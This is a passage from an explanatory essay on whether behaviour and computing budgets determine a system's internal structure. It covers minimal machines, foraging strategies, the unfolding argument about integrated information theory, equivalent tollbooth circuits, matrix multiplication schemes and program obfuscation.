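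Part of its aim is to answer the objection that a physical system has no computational organisation of its own, because an observer can call one voltage "1" and another "0", or swap the labels. The minimal machine does not depend on these labels. Once a theorist has chosen the inputs and outputs, the system's responses determine which states are equivalent. The choice of interface still matters a great deal, since adding or removing an output can change which states we merge.

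A lookup table that matches only the present input to an output has no memory, so it usually cannot match a person's behaviour. The theory implies that a table covering every possible history, however, reduces to the same minimal machine as the system it copies. For example, a table that reports parity for up to 20 binary inputs has a tree of 2,097,151 nodes. Merging the nodes with the same future behaviour leaves 41, one for the start and two for each number of inputs from 1 to 20. If the table had no limit on inputs, two would remain.

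Kanai and Ma say that anyone who thinks consciousness depends only on the minimal machine cannot deny it to a lookup table just because it is a table, and would have to name some further property that the table lacks. They do not conclude that lookup tables are conscious.

That demand is fair, but it is not enough for Block's opponents. Kanai and Ma say their view differs from behaviourism because it covers everything a system would do, not just what it does. But the behaviourist definition of intelligence that Block set out to refute also covered replies to any possible sequence of remarks. The proof also constructs the minimal machine from complete behaviour alone. So if the interface contains only ordinary inputs and outputs, a theory about the minimal machine is a theory about complete behaviour, and it cannot take into account the processing that Block thought essential.

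The theory also has trouble with experiences that never affect behaviour. Suppose a woman has a dream, but whenever she wakes and whatever happens afterwards, she will behave exactly as if she had slept without dreaming. If the interface covers only her outward behaviour, we would merge her dreaming and dreamless states, and the theory would have to say that they do not differ in consciousness. A theorist could avoid this by adding her brain activity to the interface, but then her outward behaviour would no longer determine the relevant structure.

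Kanai and Ma allow for such additions. They think that if timing, the body or the response to internal interventions matters to consciousness, a theorist should include it in the interface or in a richer version of the minimal machine.

### Many programs for one foraging task

Biologists rarely know an animal's complete behaviour. Often they know only that it does well at some task, which narrows down its possible internal structures much less than complete behaviour would. Ma and Hermundstad (2024), in *A vast space of compact strategies for effective decisions*, calculated how much less for a task that researchers have given to people, monkeys, rodents and flies.

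In this task, an animal repeatedly chooses between two ports. One port gives a reward more often than the other, but on each step the ports have a 5% chance of swapping roles. The animal never sees the swap and has to infer it from the rewards it does and doesn't get.

The best strategy is to keep a number between −1 and 1 that represents how strongly the evidence supports one port over the other. After each visit, the animal updates this number by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, and then goes to the port with the stronger support. To do this perfectly, it would need to store the number with unlimited precision, which requires infinitely many states.

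Ma and Hermundstad studied what programs with two to five states can do. Each program is a Moore machine in which the output of each state is the port to visit. Two arrows lead out of each state, one for a reward and one for no reward. The best two-state program is "win-stay, lose-go", which has one state for each port, stays in the same state after a reward and moves to the other state after no reward.

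A program with *M* states has two possible ports for each state and *M* possible destinations for each of its 2*M* arrows. That gives 2<sup>*M*</sup> × *M*<sup>2*M*</sup> combinations, or 312,500,000 for five states. Many of these are copies that differ only in the names of the states or in which port is which. Ma and Hermundstad removed the copies, along with programs that get trapped in some of their states or move through them in a fixed rhythm. They also removed every program with states that could be merged without changing its behaviour. This left 268,536 programs.

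They call a program good if it earns more than win-stay, lose-go, but their counts appear to include win-stay, lose-go itself as the only good two-state program.

| Maximum number of states | Programs | Good programs | Good programs with a Bayesian structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 129 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 5,108 | 108 | 26 |
| 5 | 268,536 | 4,230 | 58 |

A program has a Bayesian structure if it is a coarse version of the best strategy. Its states then form a line, from most confident in one port to most confident in the other, and the outcome of each visit moves the program along this line. The states of the other 4,172 good programs cannot be arranged in such a line. A scientist who considered only coarse versions of the best strategy would therefore miss almost 99% of the good programs.

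The good programs vary in performance. According to Ma and Hermundstad, an animal that chose at random would get a reward on 25% of its visits. Win-stay, lose-go gets one on 27.8%, the best five-state program on 30.4% and the best possible strategy on 31.6%. Win-stay, lose-go achieves about two-fifths of the possible improvement over chance, and the best five-state program about four-fifths.

The number of good programs depends on the standard we set and on the task. If we required the highest reward rate that five states allow, only the best program and any that tied with it would remain. When the ports swap roles more often, win-stay, lose-go does almost as well as the best possible strategy, so other programs can beat it only slightly.

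### Telling the good programs apart

None of the listed programs has states that could be merged, each can get from any of its states to any other, and no two are copies. The uniqueness theorem therefore implies that no two have the same complete behaviour, whichever states they start in. So although the programs perform equally or similarly well, any difference in structure between them makes some difference to what they would do.

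In practice, this difference can be hard to see. Ma and Hermundstad described behaviour as a sequence of wins and losses, each followed by staying at the same port or going to the other one. Each step has four possible combinations, so ten steps have 1,048,576 possible sequences. They calculated how often each program would produce each sequence in the long run, and how easily an observer would mistake one program for another.

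Ma and Hermundstad did this for 4,492 programs, the good ones plus 262 slightly worse ones that were needed to connect all the good ones through a series of small changes. They found that an observer could distinguish 561 programs (12.5%) both from the rest of the group and from the programs with a Bayesian structure. Some of these 561 may be among the slightly worse programs. The count is also partly a matter of convention, because it depends on a threshold the researchers chose.

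Another 1,452 programs behaved much like the Bayesian ones but did not have a Bayesian structure. An observer who saw an animal behave this way could easily conclude that it was tracking its confidence in each port, even if its states did not represent confidence.

These programs are hard to distinguish because rewards in the foraging task arrive by chance and an observer cannot see which state a program is in. As a result, most of the sequences that one program produces are also produced by many others. An experimenter who knew the current states of two five-state programs, and could decide which visits to reward, would need at most eight outcomes to make them choose different ports. An experimenter who controls the inputs can thus learn more about internal structure than one who only watches.

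Ma and Hermundstad also examined the effect of changing one part of a program, either the port that a state selects or the destination of an arrow. They arranged the 4,492 programs in a tree that links each program to a similar one a single change away. Only 28 of the links involved a marked change in behaviour. The method chose the most similar neighbour available for each program, so this result does not show that most single changes have little effect on behaviour. But it suggests that an animal's internal strategy could change a good deal through small steps with little visible effect.

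The paper recommends that biologists study every program consistent with an individual animal's behaviour, instead of fitting one preferred model to the average animal. Even that would not establish what happens in the brain, since many networks of neurons could run the same program.

### A theorem about loops

Good performance in a single finite environment doesn't rule out a lookup table, because a large enough table can get as close as we like to the best possible score. Winter Cross, a Dovetail research fellow, proved a theorem that avoids this problem by letting the environment grow without limit. *Upcoming Dovetail fellow talks & discussion* lists Cross's talk on the result, *Robust Finite Policies are Nontrivially Structured*, for early 2026.

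A policy is a rule that chooses an action based on a goal and everything that has happened so far. Cross considers policies that run on machines with finitely many states, in a series of environments that each contain the previous one. Each environment has a finite list of tasks, each consisting of a starting situation and a goal. A policy's score is the sum of its chances of success over all the tasks. This score never falls as the environment grows, and the theorem concerns how fast it rises.

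A lookup-table policy lists actions for finitely many combinations of goal and history, and takes one default action in every other case. It therefore repeats the default action on all but finitely many tasks, so its score is at most a fixed amount higher than that of a policy that always takes the default action. A policy whose score grows faster than that of every fixed-action policy will eventually outperform every lookup table, so it cannot be a lookup table.

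Such a policy must choose at least two different actions in infinitely many cases each. Otherwise, all but finitely many cases would have the same action, and a table could list the exceptions. A machine with *n* states that reads *n* or more inputs must visit some state twice, so it goes round a loop. Infinitely many cases must include arbitrarily long ones, so the machine goes round a loop in some of the cases leading to each action. Cross concludes that the machine contains at least two distinct cycles, one leading to each action.

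The two cycles can be part of the same loop. A machine with two states could switch from one to the other after every input and take a different action in each. Its single loop counts as two cycles because each action occurs at a different point on it. The theorem does exclude a machine whose only loop is a single state that it can never leave, which is how a finite-state machine runs a lookup table with a default action.

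Cross was motivated by the conjecture that a system that behaves like an agent must also have the internal structure of an agent. Two cycles are a very small step in that direction. The two-state parity machine has them, and so do all 268,536 foraging programs, because each program can get from any of its states to any other. These programs include win-stay, lose-go and its opposite, which leaves a port after a reward and stays after a failure. Ma and Hermundstad found that this opposite strategy gets a reward on only 17.6% of its visits, far fewer than an animal that chooses at random. The cycles are necessary for the kind of success Cross defines, but someone who found them in a machine would still know almost nothing about how well it performs, or whether it contains a model of its environment or searches for ways to reach its goals.

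## Circuits with and without feedback that compute the same thing

The cycles in Cross's theorem are paths through a machine's states, but the wiring between a machine's parts can also contain loops. A circuit has feedback, or is recurrent, if a signal can leave a part and later return to affect it. In a feedforward circuit, signals travel only one way, from the inputs through successive layers to the outputs. The brain has a great deal of feedback. In vision, for example, later areas send signals back to the earlier areas they receive input from.

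Some theories hold that consciousness requires feedback. If a feedforward circuit can do everything a recurrent one does, these theories imply that two systems could behave identically while only one was conscious.

### Unrolling a recurrent network

The two-state parity machine needs only one on-off unit, which switches whenever a 1 arrives. Its new value depends on its old one, so the unit feeds back into itself. We can remove the loop for 20 inputs by building a row of 20 units. The first unit takes the first input, and each later unit combines the next input with the value of the unit before it. The row gives the same reports, and no unit updates more than once.

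This method, called unrolling, works for any recurrent network that updates in steps. We copy all the units once for each step and connect each copy to the next in the way the original units connect to one another. A network of *N* units that runs for *T* steps becomes a feedforward network of about *N* × *T* units.

Both networks carry out about *N* × *T* updates, so a limit on the total number of updates generally allows both or neither. A limit on components can rule out the unrolled network while allowing the recurrent one, because the unrolled network needs a new copy of each unit for every time step. If a network updated a thousand times a second, unrolling an hour of its activity would take 3.6 million copies of every unit. The result would still be far smaller than Block's table, because the unrolled network grows only in proportion to the length of the conversation.

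Unrolling works only for a duration fixed in advance, because after *T* steps there are no layers left. We could keep sending new inputs through the same layers, but each signal would leave the network after the last layer, so the output could depend only on recent inputs. A feedforward network of finite size therefore cannot report parity for an unlimited sequence. In *Consciousness* (2014), the neuroscientists Giulio Tononi and Christof Koch limit the equivalence to computations with a maximum number of time steps, and add that the feedforward copy will generally need many more nodes and connections.

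### Why integrated information theory distinguishes equivalent circuits

Tononi is the main author of integrated information theory (IIT), which starts from features that its proponents think every experience has. One is unity, meaning that we experience the left and right halves of a scene together. The proponents then ask what a physical system must be like to have these features. Their answer for unity is that the system must affect itself as a whole, in a way that its separate parts would not.

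To measure this, a theorist works out how strongly the system's present state constrains its own previous and next states, then searches all the ways of cutting the system into parts for the cut that makes the least difference, after adjusting for the number of connections it affects. The amount lost at this cut is the system's integrated information, φ. In a feedforward circuit, later units never affect earlier ones, so some cut loses nothing and φ is zero. According to IIT, such a circuit cannot be conscious as a whole. To count as conscious, a system with a positive φ must also have a higher φ than any overlapping system. IIT measures how much consciousness the system has by another quantity, Φ, which is the sum of the integrated information in all the causes and effects its parts specify within it and in the overlaps between them.

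In *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*, Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues (2022) apply these measures to three devices that count coins. Each has three on-off units, goes through eight states in the same order and gives a signal after every eighth coin. They differ only in how their units affect one another. The first two each form a single whole with a φ of 2, but Φ is 21.01 for the first and 3.64 for the second. In the third, one unit affects the other two but they don't affect it, so φ is zero for the whole device, which splits into two smaller systems with low values of Φ.

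Albantakis and colleagues sum up the lesson as "being is not doing" and infer that a digital computer might reproduce everything a conscious person does without having any comparable experience.

### The unfolding argument

In *The Unfolding Argument*, Doerig, Schurger and colleagues (2019) argue that this conclusion takes IIT outside science. They apply the argument to every theory that identifies consciousness with a particular pattern of interaction between parts. These theories also include recurrent processing theory, according to which the first sweep of signals through the visual system is unconscious and consciousness begins when later areas send signals back.

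Their argument has four premises:

1. The science of consciousness relies on physical measurements, which it ultimately checks against people's reports.
2. For every recurrent system there are feedforward systems with the same input-output function, and vice versa.
3. No experiment can distinguish two systems with the same input-output function, unless it measures their internal workings.
4. Scientists cannot assume in advance that some kind of brain activity indicates consciousness, because the relation between the two is what they are trying to discover.

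Defenders of a theory that consciousness requires feedback then face a dilemma. If they accept that a feedforward copy of a conscious system is conscious, the theory is false. If they deny it, no experiment could show that they are right.

Doerig and colleagues imagine a surgeon who replaces the part of a woman's brain that processes sound with a feedforward implant. The implant responds to incoming nerve signals with the same outputs as the original tissue. She still says she hears and enjoys the rain, and every hearing test gives the same result as before. IIT and recurrent processing theory could imply that her experience of sound has changed, but nothing she says or does would be evidence of the change.

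We could also raise φ as high as we liked without changing a feedforward network's behaviour. We would add a recurrent device with a very high φ, followed by a circuit that undoes the device's effect on the signal. By choosing the device, we could even build a system that reports seeing a cat while, according to IIT, it experiences the smell of ham. A tight limit on components would rule out these additions.

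The second premise holds only for a limited duration, but that is enough for the argument because every experiment ends. Doerig and colleagues also note that both recurrent and feedforward networks have played Atari video games better than people. This is weaker support, because networks with similar scores can still behave differently, as the foraging programs did.

Doerig and colleagues accept that feedforward networks usually need many more neurons than equivalent networks with feedback, although image recognition is an exception. They suggest that brains have feedback because they must fit inside a skull and save energy, and that φ may for this reason correlate with consciousness in people without being identical to it. *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (Albantakis, 2025) describes simulations that fit the first part of this explanation. The neural networks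 of simple agents evolved to have more integrated information when the agents faced biological constraints and a sufficiently complex environment.

### Two circuits for one tollbooth

Removing feedback does not always require more components, so even a tight budget may not determine whether a circuit has feedback. Hanson and Walker (2020), in *Formalizing Falsification for Theories of Consciousness Across Computational Hierarchies*, designed a circuit with feedback and an equivalent one without it that needs no more components. Both run a tollbooth that raises its barrier after eight quarters. The minimal machine for this task has eight states, so three bits of memory are just enough.

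Each circuit stores its three bits in three flip-flops, which are standard electronic memory devices. When a coin arrives, a flip-flop can keep its value, switch it, or set it to 0 or 1, depending on two control signals. The circuits use different codes for the eight states:

| Quarters since the barrier last rose | State | Code in the circuit with feedback | Code in the one-way circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
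| 0 | A | 000 | 000 |
| 1 | B | 110 | 100 |
| 2 | C | 010 | 010 |
| 3 | D | 101 | 110 |
| 4 | E | 111 | 001 |
| 5 | F | 011 | 101 |
| 6 | G | 001 | 011 |
| 7 | H | 100 | 111 |

The one-way circuit is a binary counter with the least significant digit first. Every coin switches the first flip-flop. A coin also switches the second if the first holds 1, and the third if the first two both hold 1, so no flip-flop affects an earlier one.

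Hanson and Walker chose the other code at random, and it produces feedback. For example, when the third flip-flop holds 0, it changes to 1 only if the first holds 0 and the second holds 1. When the first holds 1, it stays at 1 only if the second holds 0 and the third holds 1. The first and third flip-flops therefore affect each other. Hanson and Walker calculated that integrated information is positive in every state of this circuit and zero in every state of the one-way circuit.

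Their formulas for the control signals show what each circuit needs:

| Resource | Circuit with feedback | One-way circuit |
|---|---|---|
| States | 8 | 8 |
| Memory | 3 flip-flops | 3 flip-flops |
| Two-input logic gates, not counting inverters | 6 (5 after simplification) | 1 |
| Updates per coin | 1 for each flip-flop | 1 for each flip-flop |

Even the tightest possible limit on memory or states allows both circuits. A limit on logic gates could exclude the circuit with feedback while allowing the one without. A computing budget therefore doesn't always favour feedback.

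The circuit is "one-way" in a weaker sense than an unrolled network, because each flip-flop's next value still depends on its own present value. These self-loops let the circuit run indefinitely. Unrolling the circuit to remove them would require three units for every coin, or 24,000 for a thousand cars.

To avoid feedback between flip-flops without using more memory, an engineer must be able to split the states into equal halves so that the present half determines the next one, and then split those halves in the same way until each group has one state. In the tollbooth, the first split is between odd and even numbers of coins. If state A keeps the code 000, the other seven codes can be assigned in 5,040 ways, and only 96 of them give a one-way circuit.

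Other machines have no such circuit. Suppose the toll is six quarters and a coin arrives at every clock tick. The first flip-flop in a one-way chain must settle into a pattern that repeats every one or two ticks. Each later flip-flop either keeps the period of the ones before it or doubles it, so the period of the whole chain is a power of two. A signal that comes every sixth tick would need a period divisible by six, and no power of two is, so no chain of flip-flops can run this tollbooth indefinitely, however long it is.

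Hanson and Walker appeal to the Krohn–Rhodes theorem, which says that elementary components connected in one direction can reproduce any deterministic machine with finitely many states, though they usually need extra memory. But to count six quarters, one of these components has to count to three, and a counter to three built from flip-flops has feedback inside it. So if a system consists of on-off parts and must run without limit, we can sometimes tell from its behaviour that it contains feedback.

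### Whether reports are the only evidence

Hanson and Walker see the eight-quarter tollbooth as a clear case against IIT. If scientists infer consciousness from behaviour, they must draw the same conclusion about both circuits, so IIT is wrong about at least one. If they infer it from the way the flip-flops encode the states, they are relying on the same information as IIT's prediction, so the prediction cannot fail.

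IIT's defenders accept that equivalent systems can differ in experience, but they dispute the standard of evidence. SelfAwarePatterns' blog post *A response to the unfolding argument* (2020) summarises a published reply that in effect adds "except for consciousness" to the claim that equivalent systems are indistinguishable. According to the reply, we may also count what we know about a person's insides in the person's favour when we compare them with a black box. Albantakis argues that healthy adults can check reports against their own experience, whereas the feedforward substitute would have no experience to check. She thinks the outcome of the dispute will depend on which theory best explains the details of human experience.

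This reply shows that two systems can differ in ways that reports don't reveal. That is enough to resist the claim that IIT must be false, but it gives weaker support to the claim that IIT is true. In human brains, feedback and the functions it performs occur together, so reports that support a theory about feedback generally also support a theory about those functions. To justify accepting IIT, it would have to explain more than its rivals do, for example, why space feels extended.

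Herzog, Schurger and Doerig (2022), in *First-person experience cannot rescue causal structure theories from the unfolding argument*, answer that IIT undermines itself. If experience can change while every report stays the same, they argue, experience has no effect on reports and we cannot trust what people say about it. But IIT bases its axioms on such reports. The first step of this argument is unjustified. A smoke alarm can sound because of a fire or because somebody pressed the test button, and it doesn't follow that fires have no effect on alarms. A woman's experience could likewise cause her reports even if something else caused the same words in a feedforward copy of her. The copy would still insist that it had experiences, however, so nobody could tell from that alone which of the two was speaking.

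Theories that define consciousness by function avoid the dilemma. In global workspace theory, for example, information becomes conscious when it is available to many processes across the brain. Doerig and colleagues sketch a feedforward network that achieves this by copying the information from layer to layer, so that other processes can read it at any step. Johannes Kleiner and Erik Hoel later generalised the unfolding argument and concluded that it threatened most current theories, including functionalist ones. Ganesh (2021) answers them in *No Substitute for Functionalism*, using the two tollbooth circuits. The code 100 in the circuit with feedback and the code 111 in the one-way circuit both stand for state H. A functionalist theory based only on the abstract states therefore makes the same prediction for both circuits.

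### Perturbations that distinguish the circuits

Hanson and Walker describe their circuits as differing only in how they label the states, which understates the difference. Someone who only inserted coins would never discover it, but an engineer could by changing the states directly. Suppose the engineer waits until both circuits hold 000 and then switches the first flip-flop in each, so that both hold 100. This is state B in the one-way circuit, where the barrier rises after seven more quarters, but state H in the circuit with feedback, where it rises after one.

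In *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (June 2026), Kanai and Ma put such interventions at the centre of a theory of consciousness. They now consider the minimal machine insufficient for such a theory, because a recurrent system, its unrolled copy and a complete lookup table all have the same minimal machine. Their example has two on-off registers, *x* and *y*, and an input *u*. At each step, *x* takes the old value of *y*, and *y* becomes 1 if the old *x* and *u* differ and 0 if they are the same. The output is *x*.

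For 20 inputs, the recurrent system, the unrolled version and the table all give the same outputs. The recurrent system needs two registers, the unrolled version needs 42 nodes (one for each register at the start and after each input), and the table needs 2,097,151 entries.

To distinguish the recurrent system from its unrolled copy, an experimenter holds *y* at a fixed value. Suppose both registers start at 0 and the inputs are 1, 1, 0, 0:

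| Intervention | Output at steps 0 to 5 |
|---|---|
| None, in either system | 0 0 1 1 1 1 |
| Hold *y* at 0 from step 1 in the recurrent system | 0 0 0 0 0 0 |
| Set the step-1 copy of *y* to 0 in the unrolled system | 0 0 0 1 0 1 |

The perturbation has to last, because setting *y* to 0 for a single step in the recurrent system would give the same result as the last row. Holding *y* at 0 affects every later step through one register. The unrolled system has a separate node for each step, so the experimenter would have to hold all of them at 0. The lookup table need not have anything that corresponds to *y*, and changing one of its entries would change the output for only one input history.

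Kanai and Ma conclude that the unfolding argument shows only that the systems have the same external behaviour. They leave open whether a lasting component such as *y* matters for consciousness. Doerig and colleagues could reply that they already count brain stimulation as an input. If we added a "hold *y* at 0" signal to the interface, an engineer could wire it to every copy of *y* in the unrolled system, and the outputs would match again. The test therefore works only if the experimenter must act on one component at a time.

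The unrolled copy is also easy to recognise by its size, but a one-way version of Kanai and Ma's system needs only two registers. It keeps *x* and replaces *y* with a register *s*, which is 1 when *x* and *y* differ. Using ⊕ for "1 if the two values differ, 0 if they are the same", the update rules become

*s* → *s* ⊕ *u* and *x* → *x* ⊕ *s*.

Now *s* affects *x* but not the other way round. The two versions use the same memory, have the same four states and give the same outputs for any number of inputs, although the one-way version needs a second ⊕ gate. Switching *x* once distinguishes them, because it reverses every second output from then on in the original system and every output in the one-way version.

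However, Kanai and Ma's answer to IIT makes this result less decisive. They argue that a system's real units need not be its physical elements and could be combinations of them. The value *x* ⊕ *s* in the one-way version is such a combination, and it behaves exactly as *y* does in the original. The two versions have the same internal structure if a theorist treats this value as a unit and allows interventions on it, but different structures if only the physical registers count as units. Kanai and Ma say that the system's own organisation must determine the choice, but they have no settled method for making it.

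## Different programs of equal size and cost that compute the same function

The two versions of Kanai and Ma's register system differ only by a change of variables, and it is unclear whether that gives them different internal structures. Mathematicians who study matrix multiplication face the same difficulty. By convention, they treat two methods as the same if a change of variables turns one into the other, then count the methods that remain. Matrix multiplication is a rare case in which we can count the structures a tight budget allows, because the function is exact and the cost is a whole number.

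### Strassen's seven products

A matrix is a grid of numbers. To find one entry of the product of two matrices, we multiply each entry in a row of the first matrix by the matching entry in a column of the second and add up the results. For 2 × 2 matrices, each of the product's four entries takes two multiplications, so the standard method uses eight.

In 1968 Volker Strassen tried to prove that the standard method was the best possible. According to *The geometry of rank decompositions of matrix multiplication I* (2016), he started with 2 × 2 matrices because he expected the general proof to be difficult, but he found a method that uses only seven multiplications. In the table, *a*<sub>12</sub> is the entry in row 1 and column 2 of the first matrix, and *b*<sub>12</sub> is the same entry in the second. The example multiplies a matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) by one with rows (5, 6) and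 (7, 8).

| Product | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| *m*<sub>1</sub> | (*a*<sub>11</sub> + *a*<sub>22</sub>)(*b*<sub>11</sub> + *b*<sub>22</sub>) | 5 × 13 = 65 |
| *m*<sub>2</sub> | (*a*<sub>21</sub> + *a*<sub>22</sub>) *b*<sub>11</sub> | 7 × 5 = 35 |
| *m*<sub>3</sub> | *a*<sub>11</sub>(*b*<sub>12</sub> − *b*<sub>22</sub>) | 1 × −2 = −2 |
| *m*<sub>4</sub> | *a*<sub>22</sub>(*b*<sub>21</sub> − *b*<sub>11</sub>) | 4 × 2 = 8 |
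| *m*<sub>5</sub> | (*a*<sub>11</sub> + *a*<sub>12</sub>) *b*<sub>22</sub> | 3 × 8 = 24 |
| *m*<sub>6</sub> | (*a*<sub>21</sub> − *a*<sub>11</sub>)(*b*<sub>11</sub> + *b*<sub>12</sub>) | 2 × 11 = 22 |
| *m*<sub>7</sub> | (*a*<sub>12</sub> − *a*<sub>22</sub>)(*b*<sub>21</sub> + *b*<sub>22</sub>) | −2 × 15 = −30 |

Adding and subtracting these products gives the four entries of the answer:

*c*<sub>11</sub> = *m*<sub>1</sub> + *m*<sub>4</sub> − *m*<sub>5</sub> + *m*<sub>7</sub> = 19

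*c*<sub>12</sub> = *m*<sub>3</sub> + *m*<sub>5</sub> = 22

*c*<sub>21</sub> = *m*<sub>2</sub> + *m*<sub>4</sub> = 43

*c*<sub>22</sub> = *m*<sub>1</sub> − *m*<sub>2</sub> + *m*<sub>3</sub> + *m*<sub>6</sub> = 50

Strassen's method takes 18 additions and subtractions, while the standard method takes 4, so it isn't worth using for small matrices. It saves work on large ones, because we can divide a large matrix into four blocks and treat the blocks as the entries of a 2 × 2 matrix. Doing this repeatedly for two 1,024 × 1,024 matrices reduces the number of multiplications from about 1.07 billion to 282 million.

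A scheme is any method that multiplies sums of entries from the first matrix by sums of entries from the second and then combines the results. Its cost is the number of multiplications. For 2 × 2 matrices, the smallest possible budget is seven.

We can easily produce schemes that look different from Strassen's. Ikenmeyer and Lysikov (2017), in *Strassen's 2x2 matrix multiplication algorithm*, give the identity behind this. For any matrices *X* and *Y* and any invertible matrices *A*, *B* and *C*,

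*XY* = *A*<sup>−1</sup>[(*AXB*<sup>−1</sup>)(*BYC*<sup>−1</sup>)]*C*.

We change the variables in *X* and *Y*, apply Strassen's scheme to the product in the square brackets and change the variables back. For instance, if *A* swaps two rows and *B* and *C* change nothing, *m*<sub>1</sub> becomes (*a*<sub>21</sub> + *a*<sub>12</sub>)(*b*<sub>11</sub> + *b*<sub>22</sub>). The new scheme still has seven multiplications.

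Hans de Groote proved in 1978 that every scheme for multiplying 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications can be obtained from Strassen's by a change of variables. The function and the smallest possible budget therefore fix the scheme up to a change of variables, much as complete behaviour fixes the minimal machine up to the names of its states.

### Thousands of schemes for 3 × 3 matrices

The standard method for multiplying two 3 × 3 matrices uses 27 multiplications. Julian Laderman found a scheme with 23 in 1976, and nobody has found one with 22. *New ways to multiply 3 x 3-matrices* (Heule, Kauers and Seidl, 2019) shows that Laderman's is one of a great many schemes with 23 multiplications.

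A scheme with 23 multiplications has 621 coefficients, which must satisfy 729 equations. To simplify the search, Heule and his co-authors first worked with arithmetic in which 1 + 1 = 0, so that every coefficient is 0 or 1. They then used a SAT solver, a program that looks for true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula. The full problem was too hard for the solver, so they fixed some coefficients, for example by copying about half of them from a known scheme, and used the solver to find the rest. The resulting scheme often matched the known one only in part. About 35 years of computing time produced some 270,000 solutions. After discarding those equivalent to others, they had more than 13,000 new schemes, and they could make almost all of them work for ordinary numbers by restoring the plus and minus signs.

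They also found families of schemes in which up to 17 numbers can vary independently, so there are infinitely many correct schemes. The number of inequivalent schemes is more informative, because changes of variables alone give infinitely many versions of Strassen's scheme.

That number has kept growing, and *A Normal Form for Matrix Multiplication Schemes* (Kauers and Moosbauer, 2022) puts it at more than 64,000. One way to find more schemes is a move called a flip. If a scheme computes *pq* and *pr*, two products that share the factor *p*, we can compute *p*(*q* + *r*) instead of *pq* and, wherever the scheme used *pq*, use the new product minus *pr*. The answer and the number of multiplications stay the same. In *Flip Graphs for Matrix Multiplication* (2022), random flips starting from the standard method, with products merged whenever possible, reached 23 multiplications more than 95%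 of the time. Strassen's scheme allows no flips, because no two of its products share a factor or contribute to the answer in the same way.

The latest count is in Perminov's *So Many Ways to Multiply 3x3 Matrices* (2026). Each multiplication in a scheme has three grids of coefficients: one for the first matrix, one for the second and one for where the result goes. The rank of a grid is the largest number of its rows that can be chosen so that none is a combination of the others. Changes of variables don't alter the ranks, so schemes with different patterns of ranks are inequivalent. Perminov collected 62,029 schemes, each with a different pattern. Adding those of Heule and his colleagues brings the total to at least 78,634, although Kauers and Moosbauer caution that the earlier schemes are certain to be inequivalent only in the arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0.

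For schemes with whole-number coefficients, this variety exists even at the smallest possible budget. *The rank of 3x3 matrix multiplication over F2 is 23* (Tomar, 2026) proves that such schemes need at least 23 multiplications. The proof lists more than 75 million candidates for the part of a 22-multiplication scheme that deals with the first matrix, and shows that none can form part of a complete scheme. Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs, checked the result. Of Perminov's schemes, 43,715 have only whole-number coefficients, so at least that many inequivalent schemes use the minimum number of multiplications. If fractions are allowed, a scheme with 22 multiplications might still exist.

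| Matrices | Multiplications in the standard method | Fewest known | Known inequivalent schemes with the fewest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 2 | 8 | 7 | 1 (the only one) |
| 3 × 3 | 27 | 23 | at least 62,029 |

So a tight budget can leave only one possible algorithm for one function and tens of thousands for a very similar one. This difference is not obvious in advance from the tasks themselves.

A limit on additions would exclude some of the 3 × 3 schemes. Perminov reports that researchers have reduced Laderman's scheme from 98 additions to 62 by reusing intermediate sums, while other schemes need as few as 55. But they have optimised only a handful of schemes this way, so nobody knows how many would meet a limit of 55. Whether the schemes compute the same function also depends on the interface, because they give identical results in exact arithmetic but can differ in the last digits on a computer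 that rounds its numbers.

### Functions with no fastest program

Some computable functions have no tightest budget, because every program that computes them can be replaced by a faster one. Manuel Blum proved in 1967 that such functions exist however large a speedup we require. For example, there is a function for which any program that takes 2<sup>*t*</sup> steps can be replaced by one that takes at most *t*, except perhaps on finitely many inputs. The faster program can be replaced in the same way, and so on without end.

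With those exceptions, any limit on running time that allows one program for this function allows infinitely many. Each is far faster than the last, so they are not padded copies of a single program.

Blum constructed such functions to prove the theorem, which concerns inputs of unlimited length. An imitator that only has to match a person for a limited time has a finite task, so on any given kind of computer, some program for that task has the shortest worst-case running time. The theorem therefore gives no reason to think that a person's behaviour lacks a fastest program, but it does show that we cannot assume every function has one.

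### Scrambled programs that no feasible test can tell apart

An examiner's computing time is also limited. Someone who can read every line of a program may still be unable to work out, in any realistic time, how it produces its answers. Cryptographers have looked for ways to make programs this hard to understand on purpose.

An obfuscator rewrites a program so that it does the same thing but is hard to understand. In 2001, Boaz Barak and colleagues defined one version of this, indistinguishability obfuscation, for circuits, which are fixed networks of logic gates. Given any two circuits of the same size that produce the same output for every input, the obfuscator scrambles one chosen at random. It meets the definition if no efficient algorithm, even one given both originals, can identify the chosen circuit noticeably better than by guessing.

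If *O* is the obfuscator, *C*<sub>0</sub> and *C*<sub>1</sub> are the circuits and *D* is the examiner's test, which answers 0 or 1, the examiner's advantage is

|Pr[*D*(*O*(*C*<sub>0</sub>)) = 1] − Pr[*D*(*O*(*C*<sub>1</sub>)) = 1]|.

Brunet uses the same measure for people who judge personality clones. The definition requires the advantage of every polynomial-time test to become negligible as the obfuscator's security parameter increases.

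The circuits must be the same size because the size of the scrambled circuit could otherwise reveal which circuit was scrambled. A programmer can pad the smaller circuit with gates that don't affect its output. For example, we could build one circuit from Laderman's scheme and another from a scheme with a different pattern of ranks, make them the same size and scramble them. No efficient examiner could then tell which scheme each scrambled circuit came from, although the two schemes are provably inequivalent.

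Perturbations would not help an examiner who can act only on the scrambled circuit. The definition covers every efficient test, including those that change the scrambled circuit's gates and rerun it. Switching a flip-flop distinguished the two tollbooth circuits because their parts were visible.

Indistinguishability obfuscation is guaranteed to hide only what can differ between circuits of the same size that compute the same function. If every such circuit must have some feature, the obfuscated circuit may reveal it. This makes obfuscation unusually relevant to how far behaviour and computing budget fix internal structure.

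In 2020 Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai gave the first construction of indistinguishability obfuscation whose security depends on well-studied assumptions. Nobody has proved the assumptions, and the method is far too slow for practical use.

### Computing on encrypted data

Fully homomorphic encryption keeps data encrypted while a computation runs on it. For example, a company could process a customer's encrypted records and return an encrypted answer that only the customer can read. Craig Gentry announced the first such method in 2009.

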